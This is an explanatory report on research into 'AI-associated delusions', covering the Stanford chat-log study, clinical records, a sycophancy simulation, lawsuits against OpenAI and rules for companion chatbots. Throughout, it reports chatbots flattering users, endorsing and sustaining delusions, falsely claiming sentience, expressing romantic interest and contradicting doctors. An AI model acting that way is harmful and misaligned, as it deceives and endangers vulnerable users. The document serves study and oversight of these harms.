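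But "AI delusions" could mean delusions that AI caused or delusions about AI. Morrin prefers "AI-associated delusions", which means only that the two occur together. In a Guardian report from March 2026, excerpted on Slashdot, he called it "perhaps a more agnostic term". According to the report, the reason is that many researchers doubt AI could produce delusions in people who were not already vulnerable.

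The UCSF psychiatrists also say "AI-associated", but keep the word "psychosis" because their patient had been in a psychiatric hospital. *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 literature review, is more cautious than any of them. It treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of timing and concludes that the reports behind the term cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis.

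### Where does a delusion begin?

James O'Donnell argued in MIT Technology Review in March that the Stanford study could not establish where a delusion begins. He used an example from Ashish Mehta, one of the researchers. A user told the chatbot that they had once wanted to become a mathematician. When they later presented a nonsensical theory that they thought was groundbreaking, the chatbot drew on that wish and supported the theory.

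The delusion could have begun with the old ambition, with the theory or with the chatbot's approval. Someone who dates it to the ambition will probably conclude that the chatbot amplified something already there, while someone who dates it to the approval could say that an idle idea became a delusion only because the chatbot endorsed it. The study's labels don't show when the delusion began, because each one describes a single message and the logs contain little about the user's life before the first message.

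O'Donnell was right about the study, and his point still holds after the team's follow-up work, which asked a slightly different question.

### The follow-up preprint and the "flywheel"

Mehta and colleagues posted the follow-up, a companion paper, in April 2026. Running an experiment on people would have been unethical, so they relied on the timing of delusional messages. If chatbot messages influence users, then the chatbot's earlier messages should help predict whether the user's next message is delusional, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this predictive relationship Granger causality, and it is weaker than ordinary causation.

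The model has four routes of influence: chatbot to user, user to chatbot, and each side on its own later messages. For a user's message, it takes this form:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

Here α is the person's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, z₂ is that of the user's own, and each β sets how strongly that influence counts. The chatbot's messages have a matching equation. Each z grows with new delusional messages and fades with every turn:

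new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

A larger λ means faster fading. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear.

This model fit the data much better than the version in which chatbots had no effect on users, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom. But with about 181,000 user messages, even a weak effect would be statistically significant, so the estimates of the effect's size matter more.

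| Route of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence, in log-odds | Share of messages with odds raised by at least 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 12.5% |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 30.3% |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 28.3% |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 47.1% |

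The strengths are hard to interpret by themselves because some of the influence fades before the next message. Putting the published averages into the equations gives probabilities, which are easier to interpret. If neither side has recently sent a delusional message, a typical user's next message has about a 5% chance of being delusional. One delusional message from the chatbot raises that to about 8%. One delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%.

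The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first, but two turns later it had nearly disappeared and the chatbot's influence on the user was stronger. At about a quarter of chatbot messages, the influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than seven.

The study therefore compares the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning after the push that started it. In this comparison, users supply the push and the chatbot keeps the delusion going. The study suggests that chatbots could make beliefs clinically serious by keeping people preoccupied with ideas that might otherwise have remained harmless. Many people hold odd beliefs, and what distinguishes an illness is more often how much the belief occupies them, how sure they are of it and how much distress it causes.

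The result also complicates the usual explanation, sycophancy. A chatbot that only agreed with its user would drop a delusion when the user did, but these chatbots tended to stay consistent with what they had already written. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can avoid giving a bad reply and whether it can recover after giving one.

The preprint doesn't show that chatbots influenced users more than users influenced chatbots. The chatbots' average influence is higher, but the confidence intervals for the two directions overlap. Chatbots also wrote more than twice as many delusional messages as users did. Over all later turns, one delusional message from a user has a larger total effect on the chatbot (about 1.6 log-odds units, using the published averages) than one from the chatbot has on the user (about 0.9).

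The model also cannot identify who started a delusion. It sets every influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it attributes the first delusional message to the speaker's baseline, whatever its real source. This is a particular problem here because several participants pasted special messages into new conversations to bring back "their" chatbot, and the model leaves out any influence carried over from earlier conversations.

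Errors in the labels are another concern, because the statistical model treats every label as correct even though the accuracy check found false alarms. The labeling model also received the preceding messages, so if a delusional message made it more likely to flag the next few, the errors would cluster and look like influence. The paper acknowledges that its results don't account for labeling errors, but it doesn't discuss this kind of clustering.

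The researchers modeled only messages that endorsed a delusion, so the results don't show how users react when a chatbot corrects them. Contradicting a delusion often fails in therapy, and it could also fail when a chatbot does it.

### What clinical records add

Doctors' records supply what the logs lack, including diagnoses and some medical history, but they usually contain little of the conversations.

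Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had used psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. Of more than ten million clinical notes, 181 mentioned chatbots or ChatGPT. Two researchers read these notes, which concerned 126 patients, and judged that a chatbot may have harmed 38 of them.

People often cite the 38 cases in discussions of AI psychosis, but only 11 involved delusions. As Petrova (2026) reported in *AI and mental health*, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients whose use of chatbots seemed helpful, such as for company or to learn about their symptoms.

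The Danish team could not know what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. Doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number of cases could be much higher. Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg". The records support the idea that chatbots amplify delusions better than the idea that they start them, but this is partly because people with no psychiatric history rarely appear in psychiatric records until something has gone wrong.

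The UCSF case report describes one woman, called Ms. A, in much more detail. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took a prescription stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and started to wonder whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

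ChatGPT at first told her that it could not replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. When she kept pressing, it listed traces of him online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later, she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

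Three months later she was back in the hospital. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep again while traveling. She was still using ChatGPT, but by then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Although hers is the best case for the view that the chatbot contributed, Pierre and colleagues write that this second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement, and that this supports the view that its role was coincidental.

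ChatGPT probably helped to shape the first episode, but lost sleep and the stimulant could have been enough to make her psychotic both times. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University, who was not involved in her treatment, said the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. Another case report, Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), attributes a man's episode to substance use, although the chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted his doctors' advice.

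The largest clinical study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), came out in October 2026. It searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026. It kept only patients whose doctors had diagnosed a psychotic disorder, which left 73 people in three groups.

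| | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Neutral chatbot use | Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| In their first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospitalization | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 16 (94%) | 24 (86%) |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |

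Bergson and colleagues use the term "AI psychosis" only for the first group. Although 61% of that group were in a first psychotic episode, this doesn't show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, because a first psychotic episode isn't necessarily a first mental illness. Most of the group had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and nearly nine in ten had taken psychiatric medication.

The researchers also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, that AI was the object of the delusion in six, and that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. At least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients were therefore not in that last group. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness.

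That is plausible, but record-keeping could explain some of the difference between the groups. Doctors tend to take a fuller history when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, and may be more likely to ask about chatbots then. Age doesn't explain much of the difference, since the patients with neutral chatbot use were about as young.

The researchers found no cases in one of their categories, which was for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. This happened repeatedly in the Stanford logs. The most likely reason they found none is that clinical notes rarely record such exchanges. Bergson and colleagues say future studies should include chat logs.

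The 28 patients are 0.013% of the people whose records the Vanderbilt team searched. The team writes that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the resemblance means very little. OpenAI counted users and messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, while the team counted, over more than three years, patients whose doctors happened to write about a chatbot.

### Could a perfectly rational person spiral?

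*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) approached the question theoretically. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who always adjusts their beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence warrants. If even this person can spiral, faulty reasoning isn't necessary for delusional spiraling.

In their model, the user wants to know whether a claim is true, and starts out evenly divided. Each round has the same steps:

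1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly they believe each side.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports honestly. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

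Each report that favors the false answer multiplies that answer's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Twelve more false reports than true ones are enough to make the user 99% sure of the false answer, since 99% certainty needs odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. A user who starts to lean toward the false answer also states it more often, which prompts more false support.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users reached 99% confidence in the false answer. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The share was significantly higher when one in ten replies was sycophantic, and it reached half when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than a sycophantic one.

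They then tried two remedies. A chatbot restricted to true statements misled fewer users, but could still do harm by choosing which truths to report. Warning users about sycophancy also helped, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, warned users still spiraled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot.

The paper's title uses the word "cause", which is correct within the simulation because the researchers changed only the chatbot's sycophancy. The simulation doesn't show whether real people behave this way, because the simulated user has no friends, no other sources and no way to check anything.

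The model also differs more fundamentally from psychiatry, whose standard diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The modeled user is an ideal Bayesian, who always responds to such evidence and so would recover after enough honest reports. The model explains how a sane person could become confident in something false, which is probably how some spirals begin, but not why some people can't be talked out of it afterward.

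### How later writers used the Stanford study

Moore and colleagues are not entirely consistent about causation. They state that their work shows correlations, but in the introduction they refer to the power of AI tools to "induce states of delusion in human users", and in the conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

The Observer's April investigation argued that product design was to blame, but its argument didn't depend on the 19 logs because it didn't use the study as evidence of cause.

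In September, the American Psychological Association's magazine published *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026). The summary under the headline refers to "AI-induced psychological harm", which implies that AI causes the harm, but it doesn't attribute that claim to the Stanford study. The association's concern also rests on its own survey, in which 15% of psychologists said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 97% said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce delusional beliefs or negative behaviors. The first figure doesn't measure how many patients were affected, and the second reflects opinions about what could happen.

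Futurism's wording changed over the year. The summary of its March article on the Stanford study said that chatbots had "reinforced" beliefs in "delusional chatbot users", which suggests amplification. In October, the headline of the same reporter's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (2026) said that the products "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm, but the summary underneath said only that a recent paper had linked heavy chatbot use to severe outcomes.

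Clinical researchers have made less use of the study than journalists have. Bergson and colleagues cite ten sources, including the Danish records, the UCSF case and two tests of how chatbots respond to delusions, but not the Stanford logs. In its fall 2026 issue, UCSF's alumni and research magazine still put the matter as a question, in *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*

In a 2026 paper covered in Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that some delusions are "distributed", meaning that the person and the chatbot produce them together. The follow-up preprint fits this description quite well. The description is less useful to a doctor who has to decide whether a patient would be well without the chatbot, or to a court, which has its own tests for causation.

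### What each position can take from it

Amplification gains the most support. The logs show chatbots endorsing and extending delusions in detail, and the follow-up preprint adds evidence that they kept delusions going. That matches the Danish and Vanderbilt records, in which doctors mostly described chatbots worsening an illness. The agreement strengthens the case somewhat because the hospital patients weren't recruited through a support group or the press. But the Stanford study supports amplification only as a description of what chatbots wrote. It didn't measure how ill anyone was before or afterward, so it can't show how much worse the chatbots made them.

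People who see AI as a new theme for an old illness can point out that the study had no comparison group and no medical histories. The Vanderbilt records also support their view. They contained as many patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use as patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened. The logs rule out the simplest version of this view, in which a chatbot plays no more part in a delusion than a radio does. But most of the 19 might still have become ill anyway, with delusions about something else.

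The study gives some support to the claim that chatbots can start delusions, but less than to the other claims in the dispute. The chatbot introduced the false premise to the user who believed they could see into the future. Another user began by writing fiction and came to believe that a character was real. These two cases are worth investigating further through medical records and interviews with relatives, because the logs alone can't show that either person was well when the conversation began.

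## How has the study figured in lawsuits against chatbot developers?

The study has apparently played no part in the lawsuits so far. Reporters have discussed both in the same articles, but a search found no complaint, motion, expert report, ruling or law firm's statement that cites the study. The search was limited to two web queries for citations and the factual allegations in one complaint filed after the study came out. Lawyers usually exchange expert reports privately before a trial, so one could cite the study without appearing in a web search.

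### The cases

Two of the best-known cases involve teenagers, and the study cites press coverage of both. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims of wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. In the complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, his parents allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became their son's "confidant and therapist", and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations but never did.

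Sewell Setzer III was 14 and used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google in 2024.

The seven suits from November 2025 are closest to the study's subject. Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups behind them, describes the plaintiffs as survivors of delusional disorders and families of people who died by suicide. The survivors' losses included involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) describes one suit in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. Patriquin, who wrote about the seven suits alongside the study in The Logic, mentioned delusions and mental health crises but not the deaths.

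In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to bring 12 suits against OpenAI from around California before one court. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) calls all 12 wrongful death suits, although some plaintiffs were suing over their own injuries. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) names at least five of the November cases. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs all argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and harmed people by, among other things, reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* adds that the court found the cases raise common questions of law and fact.

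The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The Connecticut case has led to two lawsuits. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". About three weeks later, his estate joined a federal suit alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop the federal case.

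The Tumbler Ridge litigation has less to do with delusions. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the British Columbia town, injured dozens and then killed herself. The suit Patriquin mentioned, by a victim's mother, was in the province's Supreme Court. Most later activity has been in a US federal court, where victims, families and the province are suing OpenAI, which they accuse of negligence and of aiding the shooter. The company had banned her account in June 2025 for describing gun violence, and its staff discussed calling the police but decided against it, according to earlier press reports cited in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

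OpenAI had already filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits by September 18, when Weichel (2026) reported them in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) mistakenly presents the request for dismissal as a new move on December 7. A less redacted version became public that month.

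| Case | Court | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | San Francisco Superior Court | No trial date or ruling found |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | California state courts | At least five coordinated in San Francisco and pending |
| Adams's estate (Connecticut) | San Francisco Superior Court | Grouped with the coordinated cases |
| Soelberg's estate (Connecticut) | US federal court | Continuing, at last report |
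| Tumbler Ridge, victim's mother | Supreme Court of British Columbia | No later report found |
| Tumbler Ridge, later suits | US federal court | OpenAI's motions to dismiss undecided, at last report |
| Setzer, against Character.AI and Google | US federal court, Florida | Companies reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026; no later report found |

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging paranoia and delusions. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. These claims resemble the study's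 themes, but the resemblance doesn't show that the states' lawyers relied on the study.

### What a plaintiff could use it for

A plaintiff suing for negligence usually has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger. The study came out a month after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so it can't show what the company knew while most of the people in these cases were using that model. Someone harmed after March 2026 could make better use of it, especially since OpenAI helped fund the research and commented on the results.

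Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) was filed in San Francisco some time after the study. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, came to believe that he was Jesus Christ and attempted suicide in March 2025. The complaint's statement of facts never mentions the Stanford study. Instead, it relies heavily on OpenAI's own announcements, including the 0.07% estimate for signs of psychosis or mania, which are harder for the company to dispute than a university's numbers.

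But OpenAI published these figures, including the 0.07% estimate, in October 2025, seven months after Lines's suicide attempt. The complaint also cites OpenAI research dated March 21, 2025, a week before the attempt, on emotional use of ChatGPT. Østergaard's 2023 warning about chatbots and delusions would be better evidence of foreseeability than either the October figures or the Stanford study.

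The complaint also miscalculates 0.07% of 800 million users as about 800,000 people, when it is 560,000. It infers that GPT-4o was probably failing in about 73% of "critical mental health interactions" from OpenAI's finding that a later model gave acceptable answers in only 27% of challenging test conversations. A different model's score on deliberately hard cases can't support that inference.

The study fits more naturally into a claim of defective design. The Lines complaint sets out California's two tests, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The complaint names GPT-4o's memory of earlier chats, its human-like manner and its sycophancy as defects.

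The Stanford logs could help to show that such behavior was not limited to one user. Chatbots repeatedly claimed to be sentient in 18 of the 19 logs, and most of the messages came from one model. The study could also support the allegation that these features keep people talking, because claims of sentience and expressions of romantic interest were associated with longer conversations. A defense lawyer would answer that this is a correlation and does not show what OpenAI intended. Plaintiffs might want to quote Jared Moore's remark to Patriquin about chatbots having "discovered the strategy", but the defense could easily attack it.

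The study offers little evidence on the second test, because the researchers didn't measure ChatGPT's benefits or compare GPT-4o with a safer design. The later *DelusionEval* is more useful, because GPT-4o did worse on it than GPT-4 Turbo, the model it replaced. A plaintiff could argue from this result that OpenAI already had a safer model when it released GPT-4o. The Lines complaint makes a similar argument from Lines's own chats. In October 2025, when he again asked to speak with God, GPT-4o told him that it couldn't "role-play or impersonate a divine being".

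The study may be most useful in the states' cases. Those cases depend largely on whether OpenAI's statements about safety were true, so evidence of how the product behaved with several users could matter even if nobody can prove why a particular person became ill.

The study's method could prove more useful in court than its results, because both sides already argue by counting things in chat logs. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Neither side's count means much alone, because the number of refusals doesn't show what the chatbot wrote when it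 didn't refuse, and the most important replies are those that came just after a dangerous message. An expert could use the Stanford codebook to label a whole log consistently, although human reviewers would have to check the labels.

### Can ChatGPT cause this harm, and did it harm this person?

When someone blames a product for an illness, American courts often divide causation into two parts, and the plaintiff normally has to prove both. General causation is whether the product can cause that kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it harmed this plaintiff.

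As evidence of general causation, the study amounts to 19 detailed case reports. Such reports are a good reason to investigate a product, but judges tend to give them little weight because they have no comparison group. The team's follow-up paper on the timing of delusional messages is somewhat stronger evidence that chatbots influenced what users wrote, but it doesn't measure illness.

Specific causation is harder still. In cases about drugs and chemicals, some courts use population studies to estimate the chance that an exposed person's illness came from the exposure:

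probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

RR, the relative risk, is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. If heavy chatbot users developed delusions at three times the rate of otherwise similar people, the formula would give (3 − 1) / 3, or about 67%. Any relative risk above 2 gives more than 50%, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The formula assumes that the exposure causes the extra cases. The Stanford study can't supply a relative risk, because everyone in it used a chatbot and reported harm.

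Even a good relative risk describes an average person, so plaintiffs also rely on their own histories. A psychiatrist might list the plausible causes of an episode, such as bipolar disorder, drugs, lost sleep and the chatbot, and try to rule out each one. The plaintiff's own chats and medical records matter far more for this than the study's logs from 19 other people.

The Lines complaint shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's symptoms. Lines had a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. On February 10, 2025, he had a manic episode on a plane that forced the flight to divert. In the exchanges the complaint quotes, he first tells GPT-4o that he may be Christ on March 1, almost three weeks later. The complaint says that he had never had "such an intense episode" before March, which is hard to reconcile with the episode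 on the plane. A defense lawyer could argue that Lines was already manic when he brought these ideas to ChatGPT.

The plaintiff has a reasonable reply. GPT-4o later described the incident on the plane as "a sign, a summons", and when Lines worried that he was deluded, it told him that doubt was part of the journey. Under California law, the chatbot has to have been a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially, but it doesn't have to have been the only cause. A person's known illness also generally doesn't excuse a defendant for making it worse, though it can reduce the damages.

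The complaint even uses his illness to argue for liability. It says that about 3% of American adults live with bipolar disorder and that religious delusions occur in roughly 15% to 33% of manic episodes, so OpenAI should have expected users like him. The amplification theory, which the study supports best, is therefore quite useful to a plaintiff with an earlier diagnosis, who needs to show only that ChatGPT made this episode materially worse, not that it can make a healthy person psychotic.

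A California law quoted in the complaint also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove that the AI caused the harm.

### Would a judge let an expert rely on it?

A judge can exclude expert testimony that is too unreliable before a jury hears it. In federal court, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have commonly asked whether a method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is and whether other scientists accept it.

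Most of the ChatGPT cases are in California's state courts, where judges must exclude expert opinions that are speculative or that rest on material that doesn't reasonably support them, under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). The courts also generally require a new scientific technique to be accepted by the relevant scientific community. Using one language model to label another's messages could well count as new.

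The study would do fairly well on some of these points. It was peer reviewed at FAccT, its codebook is public, and Moore and colleagues report how often their labeling model agreed with people. But opposing lawyers would also find plenty to attack in those error rates. For the code that covers chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, agreement between the model and the human majority had a kappa of only .08, barely better than chance. The two conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence would also be awkward to explain under cross-examination.

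The bigger obstacle is that the study doesn't establish the conclusion a lawyer would want from it. A judge could easily accept the paper as a sound description of 19 people's chats and still refuse to let an expert cite it as proof that ChatGPT caused someone's psychosis. The safest use would be to show only that the pattern in a plaintiff's chats has appeared in other people's.

### What OpenAI would probably argue

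OpenAI has not had to answer the study in court, so any account of its arguments there is a prediction. Its most likely argument is the one it gave the Financial Times in March, an objection to the study's sample. It would probably also cite the lack of diagnoses and the labeling model's false positives.

OpenAI has already made related arguments about individual users. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it accused the plaintiffs of "selectively" quoting the shooter's chats. It also disputed their claim that updates in fall 2025 had made violent content easier for her to get. According to the company, she complained about the new version after a series of safety responses, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

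OpenAI has already used prior vulnerability as a defense. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's complaint, the company argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It would probably argue much the same about anyone with an earlier diagnosis.

OpenAI has also disputed foreseeability in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI similarly denies having the duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Both arguments concern strangers whom a user attacked. They would be weaker against a user who says the chatbot's replies injured him, because noticing that a chatbot is telling a user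 he is Christ doesn't require predicting a crime.

### Are the participants also plaintiffs?

At least one person who helped the researchers is suing OpenAI. In the study, the researchers thank Etienne Brisson, Allan Brooks and the Human Line Project for connecting them with participants. Brooks is the plaintiff in *Brooks v. OpenAI*, one of the seven November suits, though the San Francisco court's order gives only his surname. He is from Ontario, Canada, and The New York Times had described his mathematical delusions that August.

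The thanks don't establish that Brooks was one of the 19 participants. No public source matches any of the logs to a plaintiff. Some participants may well be plaintiffs, because the Human Line Project refers people to both lawyers and academics. Guessing names from the published summaries would be unreliable and would undo the anonymity participants were promised.

Moore and colleagues cite the seven lawsuits in their introduction as part of the reason for doing the research. They were still collecting logs when the plaintiffs filed in November 2025. So a man with a financial interest in showing that ChatGPT causes delusions helped find the study's evidence in the same months that he went to court.

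The study's links to lawsuits matter most for who ended up in the sample. Someone preparing a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep their logs and to describe what happened as harm, and a recruiter who is also a plaintiff may know mainly people with similar stories. The links matter much less for what the logs contain, because a later lawsuit can't change what ChatGPT wrote months earlier. OpenAI's gift to the project makes it harder for the company to dismiss the researchers as working for the plaintiffs.

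The paper discloses the help from Brooks and the Human Line Project but doesn't mention that Brooks was suing OpenAI. It should have, since many readers would not recognize the name.

The overlap could cause a more practical problem at trial. If a plaintiff's log is among the 19, an expert who cites the study as independent support would partly be citing that plaintiff's own chats again. OpenAI would have good reason to ask which logs belong to plaintiffs, but the researchers have promised not to release the logs in full. A judge would have to weigh the participants' privacy against OpenAI's right to test the evidence.

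Judge Jacqueline Corley faced a related question in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI wanted the shooter's conversations kept from the public, citing privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on electronic communications. Corley ruled that court papers containing them could be released with limited redactions, and noted that neither the Canadian police nor the provincial authorities had asked for secrecy. Her reasoning may not extend to research participants, most of whom are alive and were promised anonymity. But if other judges follow her, researchers could get chat logs from court files without going through a support group.

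## How has the study been used in making rules for companion chatbots?

The study has reached lawmakers mainly through its own authors. Four of them have testified in Washington State or Canada, and a commission that advises Virginia's legislature has cited the paper in its case for new rules. No law found so far relies on it, and the best-known laws on companion chatbots went through legislatures before the paper came out. (A companion chatbot is one offered or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, although each law defines the term differently.)

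### What the authors asked for

The paper's main policy recommendation is that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT should not misrepresent themselves as sentient or show romantic or platonic interest in users. Moore and colleagues argue that believing a chatbot was conscious often led to other delusions. For example, someone who thinks they have awakened a superintelligence may be more ready to believe what it says about a breakthrough in physics. This order is the researchers' impression from reading the logs, and they did not measure it.

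The rule would be very broad. The study's code for platonic interest covers any chatbot message that emphasizes a partnership or continuing bond, and one of the paper's examples is "proud to have walked this with you". A chatbot that congratulated a student in those words after a month of algebra practice would break the rule.

The authors also doubt that giving people a crisis line number is enough, because many participants went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot. They suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged chats and step into the conversation. They acknowledge that false alarms would be a problem, and their own labeling model produced many.

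Four of the study's authors, William Agnew, Jared Moore, Eric Lin and Desmond Ong, made nine recommendations in *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a one-page SPIRALS brief for state and federal policymakers. The brief was apparently online by late February 2026, about three weeks before the preprint, and already mentions the logs of 19 people. It recommends that chatbots avoid excessive sycophancy, make clear that they are not sentient, form no romantic or platonic relationships, and transfer people in crisis to suitable help. It also recommends that chatbots not pose as trained therapists and that the law separate mental health products from general-purpose ones. To produce better evidence, it calls for benchmarks designed with clinicians, independent evaluators, compulsory reports on test results and safety protocols, and access for outside auditors.

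The brief also draws on tens of thousands of tests that the team ran on commercial chatbots, so not all nine recommendations come from the logs. Some of the authors had advised regulators before the study. The SPIRALS website lists a 2025 response to the US Food and Drug Administration about AI-enabled medical devices.

Stanford HAI's April article presented the authors' policy ideas as a public-health matter and called for more openness about how companies tune their models for safety. It left out the proposed limits on romance and claims of sentience, which are the most specific recommendations and the easiest to object to.

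### Where lawmakers have heard about the logs

Washington legislators heard about the logs before the public did. On February 20, 2026, a state House committee held a hearing on Senate Bill 5984, one of two matching chatbot bills. KNKX (2026) reported that Governor Bob Ferguson had requested the legislation and made it one of his priorities. Agnew, Moore and Lin testified. Jon Pincus, who also spoke at the hearing, wrote in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)* that all three discussed "manipulative engagement techniques", which the bill restricted only for minors.

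Agnew cited the team's review of chat logs, described severe harm to adults and asked legislators to protect everyone, according to Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill* (2026). That article is an AI-generated summary that warns it may contain mistakes, but it is consistent with Pincus's account. Pincus recalled Lin telling a legislator that clear rules about what is allowed are useful, but neither account establishes that Lin mentioned the logs. Legislators had no published paper to check the testimony against.

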